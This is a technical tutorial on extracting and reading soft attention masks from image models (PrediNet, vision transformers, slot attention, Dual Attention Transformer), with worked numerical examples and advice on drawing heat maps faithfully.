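# Reading attention heads in image models with soft attention masks

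## Attention heads, feature maps and soft masks

An attention head is a part of a neural network that takes in a set of vectors, gives each one a weight, and outputs their weighted sum. In an image model, each vector corresponds to a location in the image, so the weights can be drawn over the image as a heat map that is bright where the weights are large and dark where they are small. Researchers have drawn such maps for about a decade, for captioning models, game-playing agents and image classifiers, because the weights are among the few values inside an image model that have the same spatial layout as the image. Drawing a map takes only a few lines of code, but interpreting it requires some knowledge of what the vectors represent and how the model uses the sum.

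### From an image to a grid of vectors

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. Few models apply attention directly to pixels, because the computation needed to compare every pixel with every other grows with the square of the number of pixels. Most first condense the image into a coarser grid, called a feature map, which holds one long feature vector at each position.

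A convolutional neural network produces the grid by sliding small filters over the image. A filter is a square of learned weights. At each stop, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, which gives a large number where the pixels resemble the filter's pattern. The outputs of all the filters at one stop form the feature vector of one position. The network in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2020) takes images 36 pixels square. Its 32 filters are 12 pixels square and move 6 pixels at a time, making five stops across and five down. The resulting feature map has 25 positions with 32 numbers at each. The network appends each position's x and y co-ordinates to these numbers, because a weighted sum does not preserve the positions of its parts. A position's window is the piece of the image it was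 computed from, here a square 12 pixels wide. Neighbouring windows overlap by half because the filters move by half their width.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches instead of sliding a filter across it. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 non-overlapping patches, each 16 pixels square. It flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is called a token, a term borrowed from language models, where tokens stand for words or pieces of words. The model also adds a [CLS] token (short for "class"), which belongs to no patch and starts from the same learned vector for every image. The classifier at the end of the model uses only the final state of the [CLS] token, so this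 token has to gather all the information the classifier needs about the image through attention.

The two grids are similar enough that Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids, which feed the positions of a convolutional feature map to a transformer as tokens. But they differ in a way that matters for heat maps. In a plain convolutional network, a feature vector depends only on the pixels in its window. In a vision transformer, this is true only before the first attention layer, because attention lets every token take in content from every other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weight over most of the image. After some layers, a token that began as the top left patch may therefore carry information about the bottom right, but the heat map will still draw its weight at the top left.

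### How a head arrives at its weights

Most current heads follow the scheme of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer for machine translation. The head multiplies the feature vector at each position by learned matrices to get two more vectors, a key and a value. The key is used to match the position, and the value is what the position contributes to the output. A third vector, the query, represents the content to be matched. The head scores each position by the dot product of query and key, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The score is high when the vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. A recent textbook, *Machine Learning* (2025), instead treats the keys as detectors for certain types of query. Both descriptions work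 because the dot product is symmetrical.

A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights. With the keys of all positions stacked as the rows of a matrix K, the whole step is

a = softmax(qKᵀ), that is, aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the score of position i. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

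Take a feature map of only four positions, with made-up keys of two numbers each, and run it twice with two made-up queries.

| Position | Key | Score, q = (2, 1) | Weight | Score, q = (0.2, 0.1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.21 |

For the query (2, 1), the exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7, so position 1 receives 54.6 / 65.7 = 0.83 of the weight. This is focal attention, which appears on a heat map as one bright spot. The query (0.2, 0.1) points in the same direction but is a tenth as long. Its exponentials are 1.49, 1.22, 1.11 and 1, so the weights are nearly equal. This is diffuse attention, which appears as an even haze. The keys and the ranking of the positions are the same for both queries,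 but the gaps between the scores are different. The weights depend only on these gaps, because the ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to every score would therefore leave the mask unchanged. Even if no key matches the query, the head still distributes a total weight of 1 across the positions.

Transformers divide the scores by √d before the softmax, where d is the number of entries in the key vector, because the softmax is sensitive to gaps between scores. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards putting all the weight on one item. In the base-size vision transformer, d is 64, so the model divides by 8. Shanahan and colleagues omit this division.

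A layer usually runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices; the base-size model has 12 layers of 12 heads. Models differ in where the query comes from. In a vision transformer, every token supplies a query, which is called self-attention, so a single head produces 197 sets of weights for each image. A head's heat map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which token supplied the query. For classifiers, the natural choice is the [CLS] token. In the network of Shanahan and colleagues, the head derives its queries from the entire feature map at once, so its weights don't correspond to a query from any one position.

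### Soft masks and the other kind

A head's soft attention mask is the set of weights it assigns to the positions of the feature map. The word "soft" comes from *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), which contrasts two versions of a captioning model. The hard version treats the weights as probabilities, draws one position at random, and passes on only that position's vector. The soft version passes on the weighted average of all the vectors, which equals the hard version's average output over many draws. Because averaging is smooth, the soft version can be trained end to end with ordinary gradient methods, whereas the random draw requires a noisier method.

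In transformer code, "mask" usually means a binary array that hides certain tokens, such as the words a language model has yet to predict. The code adds minus infinity, or a very large negative number, to the scores of those tokens before the softmax, so their weights become zero. This binary mask is an input that restricts what the head may attend to, whereas a soft mask is the output of the softmax and changes with the picture. A variable named "attention_mask" will therefore rarely hold the soft mask that a reader of heat maps is looking for.

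### Heads that relate two things

An ordinary attention head outputs one weighted sum of values for each query. A relational head compares two things, and Shanahan and colleagues built such heads into their network, the PrediNet. Each head has two queries and so two soft masks over the same keys. It computes a weighted sum under each mask and outputs the differences between the two sums, along with the two positions. If the masks fall on two objects of the same colour, a difference that measures colour will be near zero, wherever the objects are.

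Self-attention has no such comparison built in, but its weights do concern pairs of positions, since the query comes from one position and the key from another. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this in an agent for Box-World, a puzzle in which coloured keys open boxes with locks of the matching colour. They treated each cell of a convolutional feature map as a possible object. After training, one head linked each coloured key mostly to the locks it could open, and another linked each coloured key mostly to the agent's own location. To test whether the first head was only matching colours, they repeated the analysis with an input code in which the pairing of keys and locks was arbitrary, and the link was still there. This is better evidence than the first analysis, because similar appearance can no longer explain the link. Still, such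 a head outputs a blend of values and contains no explicit comparison. An analyst has to find out whether it is relational, whereas a PrediNet is relational by design, although its wiring does not guarantee that the two masks land on two different objects.

### Three questions about a heat map

A heat map of the mask shows where the head attends. Finding out what the head passes on, or whether that affects the model's output, requires further evidence.

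The head's output also depends on the values. If position 1 in the example above has the value 10 and the other positions have 0, the output is 8.3 for the focal query and 3.1 for the diffuse one. If position 1 also had the value 0, the output would be 0 for both queries, but the heat maps would not change. The soft captioning model of Xu and colleagues is a less artificial example. It multiplies the weighted sum by another number between 0 and 1, which it recomputes for each word. When that number is close to 0, the mask can still be sharp even though the result is close to 0.

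The same bright spot can also stand for different kinds of content. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained Atari agents with attention heads whose keys and values each have two parts, one describing what is at a position and one encoding the position itself. A head can find an enemy by its appearance and output its location, or attend to a fixed location and output what is there. If the enemy is at that location, both cases produce a bright spot on it.

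Whether any of this matters to the output depends on how the rest of the network uses the head. In the agents of Mott and colleagues, the heads are a bottleneck, because the part of the agent that chooses actions receives the screen only through them. A vision transformer adds the output of its heads to what each token already holds, so information can bypass any given head, and later layers may make little use of that head's output. Finding out whether a head matters requires changing something and observing the effect on the output. Researchers have long disputed how far a mask can substitute for such a test.

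### From captions to relational networks

The captioning model of 2015 writes one word at a time and computes a new soft mask over a 14 × 14 feature map for each word, so every caption comes with a series of heat maps. A small neural network computes the mask's scores from the feature vector and the state of the caption so far; the dot product came into general use later. Xu and colleagues reported that the bright regions agreed closely with human intuition about the words, and that the maps for wrong captions often suggested why the model had made the mistake. Their evidence was a selection of pictures judged by eye. Training also included a penalty that encouraged the model to spread its attention evenly over the image in the course of a caption, which partly explains why the masks move across the whole picture.

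In game-playing agents, researchers could compare pictures of attention with behaviour, which is firmer evidence. In Box-World, the agent built by Zambaldi and colleagues solved 97% of levels that required a key–lock pairing it had never needed in training, against 13% for an agent that used convolutions instead of attention. This is consistent with a head having learned the general relation between a key and the lock it opens, but the score measures the whole relational module, not that head alone.

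Mott and colleagues went further towards testing the maps themselves. Some of their heads were sharply peaked and others diffuse, and most attended to the player, enemies or the score. In one check, they zeroed every weight below a tenth of the head's largest, rescaled the rest, and ran four games again. Performance did not drop, so a reader can safely ignore the faint parts of these agents' maps, but the check did not test the bright parts. They also blurred the screen at one point after another and measured how much this changed the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, the points that affected the action coincided with one head's map, while those that affected the estimate coincided with the map of another head, which attended further ahead along the maze. Finally, they pasted a fish into the game Seaquest at a moment when none ever appears. The agent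 attended to it, moved towards it and fired. Attention and action thus went together in a situation outside the training data, but the experimenters had altered the picture and not the head, so the test cannot show that the action depended on that particular mask.

A year later, Shanahan and colleagues combined the two strands by designing heads that make comparisons and inspecting them with heat maps. Their test images were deliberately plain, with simple coloured shapes on a 3 × 3 grid, and the task was to decide, for example, whether two of the shapes were the same. Such images leave no doubt about where an object is or whether a mask covers it. They also put a PrediNet into an Atari agent and judged its masks on Ms. Pac-Man comparable to those of Mott and colleagues. In the same year, Dosovitskiy and colleagues published maps of the attention from their vision transformer's output token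 back to the image, and observed that the model attends to regions relevant to the class. Such maps are now a routine way to inspect vision transformers, although these models process photographs, which are far messier than coloured shapes, and none of their heads is designed to make comparisons.

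## Extracting the masks from a model

A trained model computes its soft attention masks afresh for each image and normally discards them after calculating the weighted sum, so extracting a mask means running an image through the model and saving the output of the softmax. Saving the output is simple. Most mistakes come afterwards, from taking the wrong slice of the saved array or overlooking which axis the weights add up to 1 along. The correct slice and axis depend on the design of the head.

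### The PrediNet: two masks for each head

The PrediNet's arrays are small enough to follow by hand. A colour image enters as 36 × 36 × 3 numbers, and the convolution reduces it to a 5 × 5 grid with 32 features at each position. The network flattens this grid row by row and appends each position's two co-ordinates, as fractions from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2, which gives a matrix L with 25 rows and 34 columns. Shanahan and colleagues define the rest of the head in six equations, where h is the head's number, from 1 to 32.

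| Equation | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Q₁ʰ = flatten(L) W_Q1ʰ | first query of head h | 16 |
| (2) Q₂ʰ = flatten(L) W_Q2ʰ | second query of head h | 16 |
| (3) K = L W_K | keys, the same for all heads | 25 × 16 |
| (4) E₁ʰ = softmax(Q₁ʰKᵀ) L | sum under the first mask | 34 |
| (5) E₂ʰ = softmax(Q₂ʰKᵀ) L | sum under the second mask | 34 |
| (6) Dʰ = E₁ʰW_S − E₂ʰW_S | differences, one per relation | 16 |

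The masks are the two softmax terms in equations 4 and 5, each a row of 25 weights. With 32 heads, every image yields 64 masks.

In equations 1 and 2, flatten(L) is the feature map written as a single row of 25 × 34 = 850 numbers, which each head reduces to 16 with its own matrix. The query matrices have 870,400 weights across all heads, while the keys and the comparison have 544 each, so nearly all of the module's capacity goes into choosing where to attend. Each key depends only on one window and its co-ordinates, but each query depends on the entire image. If a shape in one corner changes colour, the keys elsewhere stay the same but every query may change, so a mask can jump from one object to another even though neither has changed. A reader therefore cannot tell from a single map which part of the image determined where the mask fell.

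All heads share the keys because Shanahan and colleagues wanted every head to select from the same candidates. This makes the masks easy to compare, since any difference between two heads' masks for the same image comes entirely from their queries.

The heads have no separate value vectors, so each mask weights the rows of L directly. Since the last two columns of L are co-ordinates, the last two entries of E₁ and E₂ give the average position of each mask. The head outputs these four numbers together with the 16 differences. If a mask has one bright spot, its average position is that spot. But if it splits its weight evenly between the top left position, at (0, 0), and the bottom right, at (0.8, 0.8), the head outputs (0.4, 0.4), the middle of the image, where the mask has no weight. In this case, the map is more informative than the head's output, because later layers receive only the average.

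In DeepMind's *The PrediNet architecture and experiment code* (2019), the masks are two variables named att1 and att2, each an array of shape (batch, 32, 1, 25). The published function returns only the final classification, so a user has to add both arrays to what it returns. Removing the axis of length 1 and reshaping the last axis to 5 × 5 gives one grid per mask, with the first weight at the top left and the last at the bottom right. The function needs at least two images at a time because one step removes every axis of length 1, including the batch axis if there is only one image, and later steps then fail. The procedure is the same for Shanahan and colleagues' Atari agent, although it computes the queries with a three-layer convolutional network instead of one matrix and uses 16 heads, so there are 32 masks to save.

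### Scaling and sharpness

DeepMind's code applies the softmax to the raw dot products, without the transformer's division by √d, which would be 4 here because the keys have 16 entries. In the earlier example, the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0 gave a sharp mask with 0.83 of the weight on the first position. After division by 4, the weights would be 0.41, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15, a much more diffuse mask. Leaving out the division raises the ratio of any two weights to the fourth power, so the ratio of the first weight to the second goes from 1.65 to 7.4.

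Leaving out the scaling factor makes sharp masks easier to reach early in training, but it doesn't change which masks PrediNet can produce. The query matrices are learned, and matrices four times as large would exactly cancel a division by 4. A trained PrediNet therefore doesn't necessarily have sharper masks than it would have had with scaling. The factor matters more when someone recomputes masks from saved queries and keys, because the wrong factor gives a plausible mask that the model never used.

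Some designs control the sharpness deliberately. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2023) uses attention to group objects and multiplies the scores by an adjustable factor β before the softmax. It also penalises the entropy of the masks during training, where a mask with weights aᵢ has entropy −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ. Entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight and greatest when the weights are equal. The sharp mask above has an entropy of about 0.6 and its scaled version about 1.3, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four positions. In a network trained with such a penalty, a mask with a single bright spot is weaker evidence that the task called for a single object, because the penalty favours such masks on any task.

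### Rows and columns in a vision transformer

Shanahan and colleagues compared the PrediNet with a network that used ordinary self-attention on the same feature map. In that network, each of the 25 positions supplies a query, so a head yields a 25 × 25 matrix of weights instead of the PrediNet's two rows of 25. Vision transformers have the same structure but with larger matrices. In the base-size model, each head produces a 197 × 197 matrix per image, with the [CLS] token in the first row and column. Each layer returns an array of shape (batch, 12, 197, 197), so the 12 layers produce 144 matrices per image. Many software libraries now compute attention in a fused step that never stores these matrices. To get the weights, the user then has to switch to the unfused version or recompute them from the queries and keys with the model's own scaling.

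Each row of the matrix belongs to a receiver, the token that supplied the query, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Each column belongs to a sender, a token that supplied a key and a value. Columns don't have a fixed sum, because the softmax runs along the rows. Here is a made-up matrix for an image of four patches, with A and B in the image's top row and C and D below them.

| Receiver | from [CLS] | from A | from B | from C | from D |
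|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The [CLS] row, which shows what the image summary takes in, is bright at A. The row of patch B is bright at C, because B takes most of its content from C. The column of patch B is bright at D, the only patch that takes much from B. These three maps come from the same head and the same image, but each is bright in a different corner.

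Adding up each column gives a fourth map, which shows how much the tokens take from each patch in total. The sums are 1.3 for A, 1.2 for B, 1.45 for C and 0.45 for D. By this measure C is the most heavily used patch, although the [CLS] token gives it a weight of only 0.1. An easy mistake is to swap the last two axes of the array before plotting, which produces a column map instead of a row map. This raises no error, but the weights in the supposed row will usually not add up to 1.

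The usual choice is the [CLS] row of the last layer. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, plotted it for each head of a model trained with DINO, their method for training vision transformers without labels, and found that the maps separated objects from their surroundings. To make such a map, one takes the first row of the attention matrix, drops its first entry, which is the weight the [CLS] token gives to itself, and arranges the remaining weights as a grid. For 16-pixel patches, *Inter-Instance Similarity Modeling for Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes reshaping 196 weights to 14 × 14 for each head. The dropped entry should be recorded first. If it is 0.9, the 196 patches share only the remaining 0.1, but a heat map scaled to full brightness will look as vivid as one in which they share nearly all the weight.

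In the last layer of a standard classifier, the [CLS] row is preferable because the prediction uses only the [CLS] token's final state, so that layer's patch rows have no effect on the predicted class. Patch rows in earlier layers do matter, since information a patch takes in there may reach the [CLS] token later.

Some behaviour appears only in the patch rows. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compares vision transformers trained in different ways and examines [CLS] and patch attention at every layer. Among the patch rows it identifies several kinds of local head, including "Offset Local" heads, which attend to places displaced from the receiving patch. A [CLS] row cannot show this pattern because the [CLS] token has no location in the image to measure a displacement from.

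Other models have no [CLS] token and instead average the final states of all patches. For these models, the average of all the patch rows is a natural substitute for the [CLS] row, because averaging a head's outputs over all receivers gives exactly the sum of the values weighted by the averaged mask. In the last layer, the averaged row therefore describes what the head contributes to the pooled average, leaving aside the processing that follows the attention step.

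Recent work on DINO gives reasons not to rely on the last layer's [CLS] row alone. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that these maps often highlight places where there is no object, because DINO trains the [CLS] token to summarise the whole image and not to locate things in it. They instead compared the patches with one another, taking dot products of queries with queries, keys with keys and values with values. Averaging the three comparisons produced cleaner outlines of objects, and on 4,000 photographs they found heads with such outlines in intermediate layers as well as the last. Their method also improved an existing procedure for finding objects without labels, raising the share of images in which it located an object correctly by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

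These similarity maps are not soft attention masks, though they can look just like attention maps and also come out of a softmax. No head in the model compares queries with each other or uses the resulting weights to form a sum. The improvement shows that the vectors contain information about objects, which is useful for finding objects, but seeing where the head attends still requires the product of queries and keys. The pictures also depend heavily on how Rawlekar and colleagues drew them. Their formula scales the vectors to length 1 and divides the dot products by 60, so the largest weight in a row can exceed the smallest by no more than about 3%, and they inverted the maps to make the objects appear bright.

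### Slot attention: dividing up the image

In both designs so far, the weights for one query add up to 1 over the image. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, turned this round. Their module condenses a feature map of N positions into K vectors called slots, each of which should come to represent one object. The slots start out as random vectors. In each of three rounds they supply the queries, the positions supply keys and values, and the module updates the slots with the result. The scores form a matrix M with N rows and K columns, and the softmax runs over the slots:

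attnᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).

Each position i thus distributes a total weight of 1 among the slots. A second step rescales the weights of each slot j so that they add up to 1 over the positions:

Wᵢⱼ = attnᵢⱼ / Σₗ attnₗⱼ.

Slot j then receives the average of the values, weighted by W. There are two arrays to save, and they can give different impressions, as a made-up example with three positions and two slots shows.

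| Position | attn, slot 1 | attn, slot 2 | W, slot 1 | W, slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

In attn, position 3 belongs mainly to slot 1, but in W, slot 2 takes 60% of its content from position 3 and slot 1 takes only 28%. Published pictures usually show attn, which is best read as showing which slot a position belongs to, not where a slot looks. A high weight means that the position is assigned more strongly to that slot than to the others. It doesn't mean that the position is important, because, as Locatello and colleagues point out, normalising over the slots stops the module from ignoring any part of the input. An ordinary head can give a blank wall almost no weight, but here every piece of the wall has to go to some slot.

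Later descriptions fit this reading. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes the slots as competing for "ownership" of each feature. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares the procedure to soft k-means clustering, which groups data points but lets each point belong partly to several groups.

The competition between slots also affects how the background appears in the masks. Locatello and colleagues found that a uniform background typically spreads over all the slots instead of being assigned to one. In a model with seven slots, a position that they share equally has a weight of 1/7, or about 0.14, in every mask. In this design, a faint glow over the background therefore means that the slots share it.

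The masks should come from the last round. Locatello and colleagues report that a slot still covers parts of several objects in the first round, and that the slots settle on individual objects from the second round on. The slot numbers have no meaning, because all slots start from random vectors drawn from the same distribution. Slot 3 may hold the red cube in one run and the background in the next, so averaging its masks over many images would mix unrelated things. Each head in a PrediNet or a vision transformer has its own learned matrices, which stay the same from image to image, so averaging one head's masks is at least meaningful.

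When Locatello and colleagues trained their model to reconstruct images, a decoder turned each slot back into a picture and a mask. Their best-known scores measure these decoder masks, which are separate from the attention masks. The scores use the adjusted Rand index, on which 0% is chance agreement with the objects' true outlines and 100% is perfect agreement. Decoder masks scored 98.8% on computer-generated scenes with up to six objects. Attention masks scored 78.0% on scenes with up to ten objects, in a model trained to list the objects' properties. Because the tasks and scenes differ, the gap doesn't measure how much worse attention masks are. The 78.0% is the relevant figure for attention heat maps, and it is respectable for a model trained without outlines. Locatello and colleagues nevertheless caution that more work is needed on how useful attention weights are for explaining a network's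 predictions.

### Relational attention: selecting and comparing

A head may also use one set of weights to select and a second set of numbers to compare. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, built this into their Dual Attention Transformer, in which some heads are ordinary self-attention heads and others are relational. A relational head computes selection weights αᵢⱼ in the usual way, from the query of receiver i and the key of sender j. It then applies further matrices to the same two tokens and takes further dot products, which form a relation vector rᵢⱼ. Each entry of this vector compares the two tokens in one learned respect. The output for receiver i is

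aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (rᵢⱼ W_r + sⱼ W_s),

where sⱼ is a "symbol", a learned vector that identifies the sender, for example by its position, without passing on its features in full. The matrices W_r and W_s belong to the individual head.

This head compares each place it selects with the receiver, while a PrediNet head selects two places and compares them with each other. This head also passes on the result of its comparison, rather than passing on the sender's content as an ordinary transformer head does.

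A map of α shows which patches such a head selects, but not the relations it computes. Suppose a receiver gives one patch a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and the relevant entry of the relation vector is 0.1 for the first and 4 for the second. The contributions are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the patch that is dark on the selection map supplies most of the relational signal. Relations don't pass through a softmax, so they can also be negative and cancel one another out. They can't be inferred from the selection map either. Altabaa and Lafferty prove that, under mild conditions, a relational head can approximate any rule for selecting an item combined with any continuous relation to that item, so two heads could have identical selection maps and compute entirely different relations.

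Their code stores the selection weights in an array of shape (batch, heads, n, n) and the relations in an array of shape (batch, n, n, d_r), where n is the number of tokens and d_r the number of relations. The second array has no head axis because all relational heads in a layer share the same relations and differ only in how they weight and combine them. To inspect a head, one can pick a receiver and plot its row of selection weights α, the same row of each relation, and ideally the product of the two. Altabaa and Lafferty illustrate the relations with a language model, where one relation was strong between "model" and the words "state", "machine" and "mathematical". They observe that the relations tend to follow meaning, whereas attention weights in standard language models often follow position, syntax and punctuation. If the same holds for images, the relation maps may reveal more than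 the selection weights, but an example from text is only weak evidence for this.

The image versions of the model average their patches at the end, so they have no [CLS] row to draw. For the coloured-shape tasks of Shanahan and colleagues, Altabaa and Lafferty cut each image into nine patches of 12 × 12 pixels, one for each cell of the 3 × 3 grid, so each square of a map stands for one possible object. The PrediNet's 25 overlapping windows don't line up with the objects as neatly. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Altabaa and Lafferty used 4 × 4 pixel patches, which give 8 × 8 maps. A model with half of its heads relational classified 89.7% of the photographs correctly, compared with 86.4% for a standard vision transformer with somewhat more parameters. The gain suggests that the comparisons are useful on photographs too, which is a reason to extract both arrays.

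The table lists the maps from all four designs. A map with "nothing" in the third column is not a soft attention mask, even if it looks like one when plotted.

| Design and map | Where the query comes from | What the weights sum to 1 over | What the map may be said to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrediNet, either mask of a head | the whole feature map | the 25 positions | where the head takes one of its two feature vectors from |
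| Vision transformer, [CLS] row | the [CLS] token | all tokens, including [CLS] | which patches the image summary draws on in this head and layer |
| Vision transformer, row of a patch | that patch | all tokens, including [CLS] | which patches that patch draws on |
| Vision transformer, column of a patch | every token in turn | nothing | which patches draw on that patch |
| Slot attention, attn | the slot | the slots, at each position | which positions belong to the slot |
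| Slot attention, W | the slot | the positions | where the slot's new content comes from |
| Dual Attention Transformer, row of α | the receiving patch | all patches | which patches the head selects for comparison |
| Dual Attention Transformer, row of one relation in r | the receiving patch, through a separate matrix | nothing | how each patch compares with the receiver in one respect, selected or not |

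## Drawing a heat map from a mask

A saved mask is a short list of numbers. A PrediNet mask has 25, and the [CLS] row of a base-size vision transformer has 196 after the [CLS] token's own weight is removed. Drawing the list as a heat map requires choosing what to plot, how to stretch a coarse grid over a fine image, where the colour scale starts and ends, and which masks to combine. Plotting software has defaults for most of these choices, and some defaults make very different masks look alike.

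### The weight, or the weight times the vector

The simplest map plots the weights aᵢ. But a position with a large weight adds almost nothing to the head's output if its vector is close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed plotting aᵢ‖vᵢ‖, the weight times the length of the vector it multiplies. They take vᵢ to be the value after the head's last matrix, the output matrix, because that matrix can stretch or shrink a vector.

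The table takes the sharp mask from the first worked example and gives its four positions made-up lengths.

| Position | Weight | Length of vector | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Position 1 ranks first by weight and is the only bright spot on a map of the weights. On the other map it drops to third, fainter than two positions that looked almost black on the weight map.

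How often this happens depends on how much the vector lengths vary. Kobayashi and colleagues measured them in BERT, a language model with 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, too little to reorder weights as far apart as those in the table, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The marker that separates two pieces of text often received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The weights must add up to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to collect, and large weights on a token with a short vector have little effect on the head's output.

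Kobayashi and colleagues also checked both measures against a reference word alignment. In a model that translates German into English, they matched each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the largest weighted length. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% for the weighted lengths and 29.8% for the weights.

Both results come from text. For images, *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) applies the same correction to a vision transformer, and *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) plots weighted lengths instead of raw weights. The spread of lengths may be different for patches than for words, so it is worth checking in the model being studied. If all the lengths are similar, the map of weighted lengths will look similar to the map of raw weights.

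Weighted lengths ignore direction, so two patches with long vectors that point in opposite directions both appear bright, although the vectors cancel in the sum. Vectors from different heads can also cancel. If two heads take opposite vectors of length 1 from the same patch, adding the lengths gives 2. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors before measuring the length, which gives 0.

Shanahan and colleagues write that they applied each PrediNet mask to the feature vectors and plotted the resulting matrix. Multiplying each of the 25 rows of 34 numbers by its weight gives a 25 × 34 matrix, but a heat map needs one number per position, and the published description doesn't specify how they got it. They wanted to show how attention is distributed, which suggests they plotted the plain weights, but the length of each weighted row would also fit their wording.

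Anyone who plots lengths for a PrediNet should use only the 32 features in each row and leave out the co-ordinates at the end, which would make the map brighter towards the bottom right whatever the image showed. Where no filter responds, the full row has length 0 in the top left corner and √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13 in the bottom right. Plain weights are the better guide to the two positions a PrediNet head outputs, because those positions depend only on weights and co-ordinates. Weighted lengths are closer to what enters the head's differences. With only 25 positions, it makes sense to draw both.

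### One position, one window

Each weight belongs to a whole window or patch, so a heat map should not show finer detail than that. The PrediNet's weights are also easy to misplace. Most plotting functions stretch the 5 × 5 grid to fill the 36-pixel image, which makes each square 7.2 pixels wide, but the windows are 12 pixels wide and overlap. The centre of the first square is 3.6 pixels from the edge, while the centre of the first window is 6 pixels from it, so a bright spot at the border appears 2.4 pixels too far out.

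Painting each weight over its full window puts it in the right place but creates another distortion. A pixel in the middle of the image lies in four windows, while a pixel in the corner lies in one. Adding up the painted weights therefore makes an even mask look four times as bright in the middle as in the corners. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of windows that cover it removes the effect.

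The patches of a vision transformer don't overlap, so stretching a 14 × 14 grid to 224 × 224 pixels places each weight over its own patch. Smoothing can still mislead readers. Bilinear interpolation, a common default, fills the space between grid points with intermediate values. Between neighbouring patches with weights of 0.30 and 0.10, it draws a slope that passes through 0.20. This looks as though the head gave more weight to one side of a patch, although it computed only one score for each patch.

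Class activation maps, which mark the regions of a feature map that raise a class's score, have the same difficulty. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) objects that bilinear interpolation ignores how grid cells relate to pixels, and instead gives each pixel a Gaussian-weighted mixture of the whole grid. This changes how the values spread over the image but isn't meant to add resolution. Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) point out in *F-CAM* that interpolation also ignores colour and texture, so the edges of the map don't follow the edges of objects. They train a decoder that uses the image to draw full-size maps. *FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the features themselves from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 before computing the map.

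These learned methods are useful for outlining objects but poorly suited to showing where a head attends. The extra detail comes from the image and the trained upsampler, so a crisp outline around a dog would suggest a distinction that the head didn't make. Smaller patches give real detail. The DINO maps at the start of Caron and colleagues' paper come from a model with 8-pixel patches, which gives 784 positions on a 224-pixel image instead of the 196 it would have with 16-pixel patches, so some of their crispness is due to the finer grid. For any given model, plain blocks show the attention without adding detail. The setting for this is called "nearest" in the plotting library that DeepMind's notebook uses, and the notebook already uses it to show the input images.

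### Halves and corners in the PrediNet's grid

The position of the windows may also affect what the heads seem to attend to. Shanahan and colleagues found that most attention fell on the centres of single objects, but that some heads attended to halves or corners of objects. Altabaa and Lafferty describe the cells of the dataset's 3 × 3 grid as 12 pixels wide, so the cells begin at pixels 0, 12 and 24 along each side. The windows begin at pixels 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24, so those at 6 and 18 start halfway across a cell.

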